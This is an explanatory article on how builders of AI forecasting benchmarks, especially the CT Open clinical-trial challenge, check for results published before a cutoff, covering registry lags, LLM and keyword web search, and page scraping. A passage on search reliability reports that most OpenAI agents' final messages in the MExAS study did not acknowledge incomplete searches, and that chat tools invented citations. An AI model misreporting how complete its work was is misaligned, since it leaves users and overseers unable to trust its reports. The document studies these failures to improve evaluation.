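# How benchmark builders check whether a test item's result was already public before a cutoff date

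## Why a test item's result may already be public

A prediction benchmark is a set of questions that tests how well an AI system, usually a large language model, can forecast real events such as recessions, elections or the outcomes of clinical trials. Each question has a cutoff date, when nobody should yet have known the answer. An *item* is one question together with the event or study that settles it. The item's *result* is what people eventually observed, for example that a drug beat placebo.

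An item tests prediction only if the system has no access to its result. A language model learns from a large amount of text, much of it from the web, and if some of that text reported the result, the model may answer from memory. A system with a search tool may find the report. In either case, a correct answer is not evidence that the system can forecast.

Even a faint memory of an item's result is enough to distort a forecaster's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calculates the effect on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Suppose a forecaster with no leaked information gives an event a 60% chance and the event occurs. The error is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. If half-remembered text moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error drops to 0.04, which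 is three quarters of the gain from knowing the answer outright. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the error, so even *w* = 0.3 removes 51% of it. The formula assumes that leaked text always moves the forecast towards the right answer, which will not hold for every item.

A benchmark builder therefore has to establish that nobody, anywhere, had published an item's result before a certain day, the *cutoff date*. Any public report of the result before then, full or partial, is an *earlier result*, and an item that has one is *contaminated*, even if nobody has found the report. The fullest account of how to check that an item has no earlier result is *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public challenge to forecast the results of clinical trials. CT Open covers randomised drug trials, in which chance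 decides who receives the treatment, and takes them from ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest public registry of trials. A typical question is whether patients on the drug did significantly better than the comparison group on some *outcome measure*, a quantity such as five-year survival that the trial's organisers commit in advance to measuring. The outcome measure is public from the start but does not reveal the result. Wang and colleagues plan to run four challenges a year, each with a three-month window in which they wait for results to appear. They have also released two test sets: Winter 2025, with 605 questions on 314 trials and a cutoff of 31 January 2025, and Summer 2025, with 857 questions on 240 trials and a cutoff of 31 August 2025.

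### From registration to registry results

Trial results come out in pieces. The sponsor, usually a drug company or a university, first registers the trial and then enrols patients. CU Anschutz's *ClinicalTrials.gov Completion Dates* defines the *primary completion date* as the last visit at which staff collect data for the primary outcome measures, though the study may continue for years. After the primary completion date, the result can appear in a company press release, a quarterly report to investors, a conference abstract or poster, a preprint (a paper that its authors post before peer review), a journal article, and the results section of the registry record. No rule fixes the order, and many trials skip some of these stages.

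Someone who searched only the scientific literature would have dated the result of Clarity AD, a trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, two months too late. The registry's *Key Record Dates* (2019) shows that the trial's record was first submitted on 21 March 2019 and went public four days later. The drug's developers, Eisai and Biogen, announced the result on 27 September 2022 in a press release headlined *Lecanemab Confirmatory Phase 3 Clarity AD Study Met Primary Endpoint*. A partner company repeated the news to its shareholders in its *Interim Report for the period July – September 2022*. The conference talk followed on 29 November, and the companies announced it in *Eisai Presents Full Results of Lecanemab Phase 3 Confirmatory Clarity AD Study*. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the article at the same time, according to BioWorld's *More clarity on lecanemab as Eisai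 and Biogen present trial data*.

Someone who relied on the registry would have done far worse. In June 2023, more than eight months after the press release, the record's list of key dates still had no entry for results. The change log in DataLookout's *A Study to Confirm Safety and Efficacy of Lecanemab* explains part of this. The record once gave 8 September 2022 as the primary completion date, but Eisai moved it to September 2025 in an update that also revised the primary outcome measures and added a study arm. Eisai later changed the date to 2027, then to 2029, and then back to 31 December 2026. The record now also covers an extension phase in which participants stay on the drug, which probably explains why the date kept moving. The log still lists the trial as active, so a builder who relied on that status would conclude that the result was unknown, even though a leading journal had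 published it years earlier.

The Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial shows an even clearer gap, because the sponsor met every deadline. The trial began on 29 April 2020. On 9 November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective, based on 94 confirmed cases in a first interim analysis. A 2021 review, *Mini-Review Discussing the Reliability and Efficiency of COVID-19 Vaccines*, records that the journal article followed at the end of that year. The registry received the trial's results on 9 February 2024, 39 months after the press release. *NCT04368728*, a page on FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that monitors compliance with the US reporting law, counts this as on time, one day before the deadline.

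### What the registry's posting date measures

Both gaps follow from the way the law works. Sponsors of covered trials must submit results within one year of the primary completion date, under a federal regulation that CustomsMobile reprints. That year runs from the end of data collection, even if an interim analysis revealed the result earlier. A sponsor seeking approval for a new drug or a new use can file a certification to delay submission for up to two years from the filing, according to the registry's *Glossary Terms* (2023). Publishing a journal article or conference abstract does not satisfy the requirement, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, so it does not oblige a sponsor to submit results to the registry any sooner.

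An older help page from the registry, *About the Results Database*, lists the reasons a record may be labeled "No Study Results Posted". The law may not apply to the study, the study may still be running, the deadline may not have passed, staff may be reviewing the submission, or the sponsor may have obtained a delay. In any of these cases, a press release reporting the result could already have been online for a year.

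In ordinary trials, the lag before results are posted varies too widely for any fixed correction to the posting date to cover. For completed paediatric trials, *Exploring the publication gap in pediatric randomized clinical trials* gives a median of 21 months from the end of the trial to results on a registry, and almost 27 months to a journal article. The earliest registry results came about 36 months before the trial ended and the latest about 120 months after it. For cancer trials the median is shorter, 12 months after completion, but Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, draws the same distinction between the day results reach the registry and the day the outcome became knowable.

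The paediatric figures also show that results often reach the registry before the journals, and sometimes appear only there. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, an analysis of 594 randomised drug trials with results on the registry, found no corresponding article for half of them. In *Linking ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed to Track Results of Interventional Human Clinical Trials*, Huser and Cimino (2013) checked 8,907 completed trials for registry results and for journal articles linked to the trial by its registration number. They found that 17.3% had only registry results, 18.6% had only a linked article, 9.2% had both and 54.8% had neither. These figures are more than a decade old, and reporting habits may have changed since. Huser and Cimino also did not count articles without that link or look for press releases, so some of the trials with neither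 surely had results published elsewhere, and a benchmark builder has to find out where.

### The benchmark's cutoff and the model's

The benchmark has a cutoff date, and each language model has a separate *training cutoff*, the date when its training data is said to end. Zhang and Stadie warn that if a question resolves after the benchmark's cutoff date but before the model's training cutoff, the model's training data may include the answer.

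Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, has a training cutoff of 31 August 2025. If a trial's result first appeared in April 2025, the trial is a valid item for the Winter 2025 test set, since nothing was public by 31 January, but Opus 4.5 may still have learned the result in training. Only the choice of model can prevent this, however thorough the search for earlier results. The search is needed to catch earlier announcements. If a company announced a result in 2023, a model with a training cutoff in 2024 may have been trained on it, and comparing the model's cutoff with a 2025 benchmark cutoff will not reveal the problem.

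Wang and colleagues therefore advise using their test sets only for models whose training cutoff, or preferably whose release date, falls before the benchmark's cutoff. The release date is preferable because published training cutoffs are only guidelines and carry no guarantee, according to Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November 2023, and it then gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They concede that the model could have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. A release date is more reliable because a developer cannot train on text that does not yet exist, although later changes to a chat product's system prompt can still introduce newer facts.

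For current models, the advice rules out both released test sets, because the training cutoffs that Fezzi collects from the developers all fall after August 2025. The earliest is GPT-5.5's, at the start of December 2025, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash's in March 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5's in June.

### Retrospective and live benchmarks

Researchers build a *retrospective* benchmark after the results are known. They pick a past date, gather events that have resolved since, and ask the model to answer as if that date were today. Most developers work this way because scores are available immediately. However, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that some risk of memorised answers remains even when researchers fix the information date carefully. In a *live* benchmark, participants submit their predictions before the events resolve. Paleka and colleagues call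 this the gold standard, but note that the wait for results can last months or years. Each item can also be used live only once, because its result is known after the event resolves.

CT Open has both retrospective and live challenges. Winter 2025 and Summer 2025 are retrospective because their cutoffs had passed well before the platform's planned opening in April 2026. The first live challenge was Summer Open 2026, with predictions due by 31 May and scoring scheduled for early September.

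Even a live challenge, where predictions are filed before the window opens, needs a search for earlier results, because a trial's result may already be public by then. CT Open publishes its questions two or three months before the deadline and chooses trials that are likely to report during the window, but results can reach the registry long after they appear in the press. If a Winter Open had taken place in 2023–24, with predictions due on 30 November 2023, the vaccine trial's registry results of 9 February 2024 would have appeared during the window. Any entrant could have found the answer in a three-year-old press release without breaking the rules, because CT Open allows every method and every data source. The organisers must therefore check the trials that reported during the window and drop those whose result was already public when submissions closed.

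### Two ways for the check to go wrong

For any one item, the check may or may not report an earlier result, whether or not one exists.

| | An earlier result exists | No earlier result exists |
|---|---|---|
| **The check reports one** | Contaminated item correctly removed | **False positive:** clean item thrown out |
| **The check reports none** | **Miss:** contaminated item stays in | Clean item correctly kept |

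Each false positive removes a usable item, which makes the benchmark less precise. If a forecaster is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points on 240 independent questions and about 4.2 on 120. A builder with a large pool can lose many items this way and still have enough, and CT Open typically starts from more than 10,000 trials. But the lost items may not be a random sample. A much-discussed drug generates more web pages that a search could mistake for a report of the result, so a check that flags items too readily may leave a test set in which obscure trials are overrepresented.

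A miss does more harm than a false positive because systems can then score well by remembering or finding the result instead of predicting it, and the systems that remember or search best gain the most. Adding items does not help if the same share of them is contaminated, because it reduces the random error but not the inflation in scores. A miss is also much harder to discover. The builder can check a false positive by reading the document that triggered it, but a miss leaves nothing to inspect. Builders therefore have a reason to err on the side of removal. CT Open does so by excluding a trial if any of its searches finds even one report of results dated before the cutoff.

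## Searching with a language model

CT Open's check begins with *LLM web search*, in which the builder asks a language model with a built-in search tool to find and report web pages. Trials that pass go on to keyword web search, where the builder's own software queries a search engine and reads the pages it returns, and to a lookup in bibliographic databases. If the language model misses a result that was already public, the later searches can still find it, but if it wrongly reports that a result was public, the trial is permanently removed before they run.

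### Two prompts for each trial

Wang and colleagues start with a cheap screen of the whole pool. They give GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, each trial's registration number, title, description and outcome measures, and tell it to stop at the first page that reports any result, whatever the date. The model answers yes or no, and they discard the trials that get a no, because a trial without results cannot be scored. This cuts the pool from about 10,000 trials to about 2,000. The instruction also tells the model to look for a page that gives the registration number, so if a trial's result appeared only in a press release without the number, the model may answer no and the benchmark loses a usable trial.

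For each remaining trial, the pipeline converts the protocol section of the registry record, which describes how the study is supposed to run, into plain text. Wang and colleagues leave out the eligibility criteria and every field that contains a date. They do not explain why they remove dates at this stage, but at a later stage they do so to keep the model from using them as clues. The same reason probably applies here, because a model that saw a completion date after the cutoff might conclude that no earlier result could exist.

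The text then goes to GPT-5.2 and, separately, to Google's Gemini 3. In the first round, each model receives the cutoff date and a request for the addresses of all pages that reported results of this exact trial before that date. Any sign of success or failure counts, even from an interim analysis, but results from a related trial or an earlier phase do not. The reply should contain only the label "LIST:" and a Python list of the addresses. Models do not always follow such a format, so the software also accepts lists in other notations and can extract addresses from prose.

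In the second round, the model gets its addresses back with instructions to visit each page, give the year, month and day of publication, and summarise the reported results in one to three points, preferably with numbers. If a page has several dates, the model should choose the one on which the results first appeared, and if it cannot determine a date, it should write "unknown". The software uses regular expressions (patterns for matching text) to split the reply at its fixed labels, then stores a date and a set of findings under each address.

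Wang and colleagues remove a trial if either model finds even one result from before the cutoff date. For the remaining trials, they repeat both rounds with pages from the cutoff date onwards. If neither model finds a result then either, they drop the trial, because the yes from the first screen was probably a mistake.

CT Open does not specify what happens to a page whose date comes back as "unknown". If the software ignores the page, it could miss an undated company announcement from years before the cutoff and leave a contaminated trial in the benchmark. If it treats the page as published before the cutoff, any undated report can remove a clean trial. It would be safer to pass undated pages to the separate date-extraction software that CT Open already uses for its other searches.

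### Reports that never name the number

Wang and colleagues note that many news articles, press releases and research papers omit a trial's registration number, so searching by number misses them. Human searchers have long had to work around this. For *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, staff first looked for a publication linked in the registry, then searched Google for the registration number, and finally searched for the trial's title and the principal investigator's name. They checked the first two pages of results for each Google search.

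A language model can also search for the drug's code name, the sponsor or the number of patients, and change its queries based on what it reads. Wang and colleagues saw this in a related experiment, where they gave OpenAI's o3-mini a search tool and asked it to forecast trial results. In one case, the model found WithPower, a website with analyses of clinical trials, and added the site's name to its next query to find more pages there. In another, it found a patient website with first-hand accounts of trials, searched it more closely, and reached a blog by someone who had taken part in a similar study. A lookup by registration number would be unlikely to find either source.

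The same flexibility helps with company statements, such as a single line in a financial report, and should also help with foreign-language pages. The United States, Spain and China are the most common countries in both released test sets, and a Chinese sponsor may well announce a result in Chinese first. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 can read Chinese and write queries in it, but the prompts don't tell them to, and Wang and colleagues report no test of how well this works. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a benchmark of exhaustive web search in Korean, gives some reason for caution, because nearly every model did worse when the answer was spread over several sources than when it was all on one page. However, the single-page tasks were also easier in other ways.

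### Searches that stop too early

A model must search exhaustively before it can conclude that a trial has no earlier result. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *DeepSearchQA* with 900 questions, many of which require a complete list of answers from the open web. They describe the central difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" from "it does not exist". The best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, answered 66% of the questions fully correctly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from the same family as one of CT Open's two search models, did so for 57%. In one failure, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data but stopped when it could not open the file.

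Newer models still miss a lot. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every matching document in closed collections of roughly 5,000 to 290,000 documents, where about one in twenty matched. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82% of the matching documents, GPT-6-Astra 70% and GPT-6.1-Sol 63%. The two OpenAI models did much worse as the collections grew, falling from 80% and 84% on a tenth of each collection to 48% and 53% on the whole. They mostly wrote filtering rules from a small sample and ran them over the rest without reading it. When most of a matching document entered a model's context, the model returned it 91% of the time.

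A web agent can also fail to read a page that its search tool has found. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measured this for two open-weight models. The page with the answer appeared in Qwen3.5's search results about 50% of the time, but the model opened it in only 31% of its attempts. For Nemotron, the figures were 25% and 9%. Showing the models 20 results per search instead of five brought up more of the right pages, but the models didn't open them more often.

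Language models also miss many of the papers that experts find. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, two reviewers spent 13 and 15 hours searching PubMed, the main database of medical literature, for articles on dental implants. ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a report, took 19 minutes and found 11 of the 23 relevant articles. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, ChatGPT-5 found 60% of the references that cardiology experts had picked as most important, the best score of the five tools. The wording of the prompt made no significant difference, while the choice of tool explained about half of the variation. A builder may therefore gain more from a better search tool than from a better prompt. *TaxoBench* (2026) reports even lower figures for general literature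 discovery. The best of seven deep research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and the best of three newer agents found 25%.

CT Open's task is easier than these in one respect, because finding one early report is enough to remove a trial. Suppose a search has a 60% chance of finding any given report, independent of the others. It would miss all three early reports of a trial about 6% of the time, but would miss a single report 40% of the time. The figures above are therefore too pessimistic for a trial that was widely reported. They are more relevant to a trial whose only early report is a conference abstract or a line in a company's accounts, which the later searches are also most likely to miss.

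The model's answer doesn't show whether it missed something. An empty list looks the same after two queries as after fifty, and CT Open's output format leaves no room for the model to explain how far it searched. Many agents don't explain this even when they have room. In 184 of 200 runs in *MExAS*, the OpenAI agents' final messages did not acknowledge that the search had been incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in 72 of its 100 runs. The search log is better evidence because it records the queries and the pages that came back. If the log shows that the model never searched for the sponsor's press releases, an empty list is weak evidence that none of them reported the result.

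### Different pages on every run

The same prompt can lead to very different pages from one run to the next. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research system the same cybersecurity question ten times. A typical report cited 79 pages. They compared pairs of reports using the Jaccard index, which is the number of pages both reports cited divided by the number either cited. The median was just over 0.01, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The reports agreed somewhat more on the organisations, products and other named things they mentioned, with a median of 0.12, but new names were still appearing steadily in most categories at the tenth run.

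This is an extreme case, since an open-ended question has thousands of suitable sources and two pages may report the same fact, while a question about one trial has far fewer sources. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) repeated marketing-related prompts on four AI search engines within the same day and found an average overlap of 0.32 to 0.43. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* repeated two medical prompts three times on six tools and found very little consistency in the articles that most of the tools cited.

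Some of the variation comes from the search engine and would remain even if the model always wrote the same queries. *DR Tulu* (2025), which introduces an open deep research model, compared Google's results for 100 queries sent twice in quick succession. On average, the two top ten lists for a query shared 7.67 results. The overlap was smaller after a week.

As described, CT Open has each model search once for earlier results. A second search might find a report that the first missed, and the lists are easy to combine because one early report is enough to show that a result was already public. But the gain from repetition is limited. When Gupta and colleagues drew two answers per question instead of one, the share of fully correct answers rose from 67% to 75%, and with eight it reached 86%. They do not explain how they combined the answers. If one correct answer was enough, two independent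 attempts would have reached 89%, so the system must have failed on many of the same questions each time. Repeating a search helps with reports that a model finds only on some runs, but does little for reports its search tool cannot reach.

### Invented and dead addresses

Language models sometimes cite documents that do not exist. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed*, the share of invented citations ranged from 0% for OpenEvidence, a tool built for medical questions, to more than 80% for ChatGPT, though the samples were small. In the dental implant comparison, ChatGPT's final selection of 13 articles included two that the reviewers describe as irrelevant and nonexistent. In the cardiology comparison, ChatGPT-5 invented references when asked for long lists. This is a concern for CT Open, whose first prompt asks for every page the model can find, with no upper limit.

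The second round should catch most invented addresses, because the model has to visit each page before it can give a date. But the prompt doesn't cover pages that fail to open. The model can leave such a page out or write "unknown" for the date, or it may guess a plausible date and result from the address alone. Ordinary software could check whether the page exists by requesting it directly, as CT Open already does for pages from its keyword search.

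An address that fails to load may have been real once, rather than invented by the model. For example, the model's search tool may still list an old press release that a company has taken down. In that case, deleting every address that fails to load would remove evidence of a real earlier result. A builder could first look for an archived copy, and reject the hit only if there is no sign that the page ever existed.

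### Later pages and sister trials

The first prompt sets a date limit, but the model can easily break it. A trial can enter the benchmark only if its result appeared after the cutoff, so by the time the pipeline runs, each usable trial has at least one page online that reports its result. The model may well find that page first, and must then follow a single instruction in the prompt to leave it off the list.

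Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how well three models follow an instruction to use only what was known on a past date when they forecast without a search tool. They split each explanation into single statements and weighted each statement by how much it moved the forecast. On questions whose answers the models could have seen in training, the share of the weighted reasoning that relied on later facts was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B. On questions that resolved after training, it was at most 0.6%. The experiment tested what models recall, so it does not estimate how often a search model lists a page that is too recent, but it shows that telling a model to ignore later information is not fully effective. Date filters built into search engines also let later information through.

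CT Open relies on the model to report the right date in the second round so that the software can discard pages that are too recent. If the model mistakes the date of the trial's registration or of a conference for the date of the report, a page that is too recent may look like an earlier result.

A *sister trial* is another trial of the same drug, often by the same company and with a similar name and design. Wang and colleagues warn the models against reporting results from related trials, but they do not measure how often the models still do so. Their closest example comes from the forecasting experiments, where Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, was working on a trial called MIRACLE and found the results of the comparable MARVEL trial. It did not take into account that MIRACLE enrolled a group of patients that MARVEL had explicitly excluded.

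The *MExAS* results suggest why even models with good judgement could often make such mix-ups. When the agents received 100 documents, half of which matched, they scored about 93% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong documents. In the large collections, where only about one in twenty matched, 35–39% of the documents they returned were wrong. A drug with dozens of trials creates the same imbalance, since most pages that mention it are about some other trial.

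The resulting errors tend to remove trials whose results were not public before the cutoff. Drugs usually go through small, early trials before large, late ones, so an earlier-phase trial of the same drug has often reported results by then. If the model mistakes those results for those of the trial being checked, that trial is wrongly removed. This is most likely to happen to trials of drugs with a long history.

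### Hits without a second check

CT Open guards well against wrong dates and sister trials, but only for pages from its keyword and database searches. Separate software extracts each page's publication date. GPT-5 then compares the page with the trial's description to decide whether they concern the same trial, and in a further step whether the page reports results. Pages from the LLM search skip these checks. The model that finds a page also dates it and summarises the result, and CT Open excludes the trial if the model dates even one such page before the cutoff.

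The second prompt makes the model less likely to reject a page it has wrongly listed as a match, because Wang and colleagues introduce the pages there as reporting outcomes for the exact trial. Whether they do still needs to be checked. The prompt does repeat that the study must match, and it allows the model to omit pages that do not qualify.

Some false positives are acceptable in CT Open, but their number is unknown. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the roughly 2,000 trials each search removed, and their manual review covered trials that had passed, so it could not find clean trials that the pipeline had removed. The remedy would be simple because the software already exists. The builder could put the addresses from the LLM search through the same date extraction and the same two questions as all other pages, and keep a trial if these checks ruled out every hit.

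This need not add many misses. The builder could still remove a trial if the page was unreadable or the two dates disagreed, and keep it only when clear evidence showed that the page was too recent or was about another trial.

### Two companies' models

CT Open uses models from two companies, which helps only to the extent that one finds what the other misses. Suppose each model misses 30% of contaminated trials. If their misses are independent, both miss 9% of them. If they always miss the same trials, the figure stays at 30%. A second model can also increase false positives, because a hit from either model removes the trial. If each wrongly flags 5% of clean trials and their errors are independent, together they remove almost 10% of clean trials.

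*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes a test in which the deep research tools of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI received the same prompt several times. The tools returned few of the same papers, but each tool's results also overlapped little from run to run. Two runs of one model may therefore differ almost as much as runs of two models, so low overlap alone does not show that a second company's model finds anything a repeat run would miss.

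Whether search tools miss the same pages is a better test of their independence, and there is evidence that some do. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) checked whether search agents found copies of test questions with their answers on HuggingFace, a website that hosts datasets. Three agents from the company Perplexity found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general-knowledge test. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a HuggingFace page. Han and colleagues suspect that several of the search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The experiment dates from mid-2025 and the tools may have changed since, but at that time OpenAI's and Google's agents would have given a builder the same gap, and adding Perplexity's would have closed it.

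Some material may be impossible for any of the models to find, such as the blurred photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn that a human reviewer found but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could not. For everything else, a builder can use the pipeline's existing records to estimate how much the second model adds. If Gemini 3 regularly finds confirmed earlier results that GPT-5.2 missed, it is worth paying for, and a third model might be too. If the two nearly always find the same trials, they may both be thorough or may both miss the same ones, and only a search by some other method can show which.

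## Keyword search and page scraping

CT Open's second search is a keyword web search. A language model writes one of the queries and later judges the pages, but ordinary software runs the searches, so the model doesn't choose which pages to open or when to stop.

### Six searches for each trial

Wang and colleagues use the API of Brave Search, an engine with its own *index*, the stored collection of pages it searches. For each trial that has passed the LLM search, the software sends three queries: the trial's brief title, its registration number, and a sentence that GPT-5 writes from the registry record. They give GPT-5 the trial's identifiers, tags, eligibility criteria and other details, and instruct it to write one sentence that would find the trial's outcomes.

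The software runs each query with and without a date filter and collects up to 100 results each time, so one trial can yield 600 addresses, many of them duplicates. According to Brave's *Service APIs*, the interface returns at most 20 results per page and ten pages per query, so 100 results take five requests. This is many more results than the two pages of Google results that the California reviewers checked, which matters because a line in a company's accounts may well rank 70th.

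The registry title of Clarity AD, the lecanemab trial, begins "A Study to Confirm Safety and Efficacy of Lecanemab". The press release that first gave the result had the headline "Lecanemab Confirmatory Phase 3 Clarity AD Study Met Primary Endpoint". A search using the registry title shares little with that headline except the drug's name, whereas a query such as "results of the Clarity AD phase 3 study of lecanemab on its primary endpoint" matches it almost word for word. A search for the registration number finds the press release only if the number appears on the page.

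| Query | Finds best | Tends to miss | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief title | Papers and abstracts that keep the registry's wording | News that uses only the trial's short name | Other trials with nearly the same title |
| Registration number | Pages that print the number | Any report that omits it | Copies of the registry record, without results |
| GPT-5's sentence | Press releases and news about the drug | Reports that use a name GPT-5 left out | Sister trials and general articles about the drug |

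These strengths and weaknesses follow from the words in each query. Wang and colleagues do not report how many pages or earlier results each type of query found.

The interface's settings also affect the results. Brave matches an exact phrase only if the query puts it in quotation marks, and Wang and colleagues do not mention quoting the registration number. Without quotation marks, Brave can return pages that do not contain the number. The default country is the United States and the default language is English, according to skills.sh's *web search*, so a builder checking a Chinese sponsor's trial should repeat the queries with other settings. Each query is limited to 400 characters and 50 words, according to Glama's *brave web search*. The instructions to GPT-5 do not mention this limit, and a sentence with many eligibility criteria could exceed it.

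The date filter could easily exclude the page the builder needs. Wang and colleagues base its range on the trial's start date and the earliest available date of completion or results submission. If the range ends at completion, as this description suggests, the filtered search mainly finds interim results. Clarity AD's record once gave a primary completion date 19 days before the press release, so a filter ending on that date would have excluded the release. According to Glama, the filter also uses the date Brave discovered a page, which may be long after publication. The unfiltered searches address both problems if the page ranks among the first 100 results.

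### Fetching the pages

The software then retrieves each page according to its type. For PubMed, preprint servers and other known archives, it requests the full text and publication date from the archive's own database. It downloads PDFs and converts them to text with DeepSeek-OCR2, an optical character recognition model that reads images of pages and so can handle scanned documents. It fetches everything else with Requests, a standard Python tool for downloading pages, and ZenRows, a commercial scraping service that can load pages in a real browser and get past many blocks on automated visitors.

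Wang and colleagues do not report how often the PDF conversion makes mistakes. Their later check rejects any document whose registration number differs from the trial's, so one misread digit could make it reject a scanned poster that has the right result.

The software may get only the abstract of a paywalled journal article, which is often enough because the abstract usually gives the main result. A paywalled trade newspaper may show only a headline and a sentence, and some sites block automated visitors altogether. When CT Open's software looks for publication dates, it skips pages that failed to download and a set of "known problematic domains" that Wang and colleagues do not list. Without a date, a skipped page probably never counts as an earlier result. Wang and colleagues give no figures for paywalled pages or failed downloads, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the web the software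 left unread.

Missing text is harder to notice when a page loads it on demand. Many sites first send a nearly empty page, then run scripts in the visitor's browser to fetch the text. If the scripts don't run, the menu and footer still arrive, so the download appears to succeed and the page looks like one that reports no result. Requests does not run scripts. ZenRows can, but Wang and colleagues do not say whether they used that option. In *WCXB*, a benchmark of text extraction, Foley (2026) marks 23 of 2,008 web pages (about 1%) as having no main text until scripts run. Foley chose the pages for variety, so the share among drug companies' sites could be quite different. A builder could catch many such pages by flagging every page with very little text and loading it again in a browser.

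The search can also miss results that appear only in images or video. CT Open applies character recognition to downloaded files, but Wang and colleagues describe no such step for pictures inside web pages. For YouTube, they describe extracting a video's date but not its speech, so the software could miss a result announced in a recorded conference talk. The blurred poster on LinkedIn was a photograph, and it was on a social network that shows much of its content only to members. It was the only such case in a manual review of 50 trials, which is too few to show how common these cases are.

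*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that social media and user forums made up as much as 35% of ordinary search results. Its queries covered general topics, and the share is probably lower for searches about a drug trial, but a builder should still count how many social media and forum pages the software could read.

### Turning a web page into text

A web page is a tree of nested elements. For example, the body of the page can contain an article, which contains headings and paragraphs. CT Open's software first deletes scripts, styling and anything the browser would not display. It then walks the tree *depth first*, following each branch to its end before moving to the next, so it extracts the text in the order it appears in the page's code. It stores each piece of text with its position in the tree and marks headings, paragraphs and lists.

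What remains still contains a lot besides the article. Suppose that a builder is checking trial X-301, with a cutoff of 31 January 2025, and the search returns this invented page from March 2024:

| Part of the page | Text |
|---|---|
| Menu | Home, Trials, Sign in |
| Heading | X-301: drug X for migraine |
| Paragraph | 600 adults receive drug X or placebo for 12 weeks. |
| Box headed "Similar trials" | X-201: patients on drug X had three fewer migraine days a month than patients on placebo. |
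| Last paragraph | Update: X-301 met its primary endpoint. |

In the first case, the page has no last paragraph and X-301 has no earlier result anywhere. If the software keeps the box, the text contains a description of X-301 and a favourable result for drug X. A model that links the two will flag an earlier result for X-301, which is a false positive.

With the last paragraph back in place, the page proves that X-301 is contaminated. But if the software cuts everything from the words "Similar trials" onwards, it deletes the update along with the box. The model then sees only a description of the trial. If no other page reports the result, the check misses the contamination and the trial stays in the benchmark.

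The software has to remove only the box. If the box is a single element in the page's HTML tree, the software can simply delete that branch. Removal is hard when the site's designers have put the heading, the list of trials and the article's paragraphs at the same level of the tree, because nothing in the code marks where the box ends.

Wang and colleagues wrote many rules for particular sites. On ResearchGate, a social network for scientists, the software drops everything after the citations or references, because recommended papers follow. It also removes the "similar clinical trials" section from ichgcp.net, a site that lists trials, and "Other People Viewed" from WithPower. A general filter checks for more than 50 promotional phrases, such as "You Might Also Like", but only in the second half of a page, where these phrases are less likely to interrupt the article. The software also looks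 for reference lists, even when a page's code splits the heading into "R" and "eferences". It cuts the text where the list seems to begin, or flags the page for a closer look if there are several possible starting points.

The rule about a single reference list is the most likely to cause a miss, because it deletes everything after the list, including any correction or appendix with interim data. No later step in the pipeline can restore that text. Leaving in a sidebar box is less risky, because GPT-5 still has to decide whether the page reports results of this exact trial, and its instructions warn it about related trials. So when a rule is uncertain, the builder should leave the passage in and label it as a possible sidebar.

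### How well extraction tools work

CT Open's extractor is a modified version of Trafilatura, a free tool that applies a series of rules and falls back on two older programs, jusText and Readability, when the rules fail. Nobody has published a test of the modified version, but the results for Trafilatura itself show which kinds of page are likely to cause extraction errors.

News articles are the easiest pages to extract text from. *PACE* (2026) found Trafilatura to be the strongest tool for article text among those that work on any site without hand-written rules. Foley compared 13 tools using the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted words that belong to the main content with the share of the main content that the tool extracts. On 793 articles, Trafilatura scored 0.92, just below the best tool's 0.93. Foley developed the best tool and tuned it on the same pages, but it also came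 first on a separate set that Foley had kept back.

Trafilatura's score fell to 0.58 on forums and 0.55 on listings, which are pages with many short entries. Both types matter here because patients discuss trials on forums, and a drug company's news or pipeline page is often a listing with a line or two for each trial. Foley notes that extractors tend to keep one entry of a listing and drop the rest. If the early result is in a dropped entry, the software will miss it even though the search engine found the right page.

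Text extractors can also mishandle tables. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found that jusText generally removed tables, Resiliparse sometimes merged columns, and Trafilatura kept the layout but could lose the contents of cells. *AICC* (2025) introduces an extractor that uses a language model. The new extractor scored 0.77 on pages with tables, compared with 0.55 for Trafilatura. Trial reports often put their main figures in a table, so a lost cell may contain the only number on the page that reveals the result.

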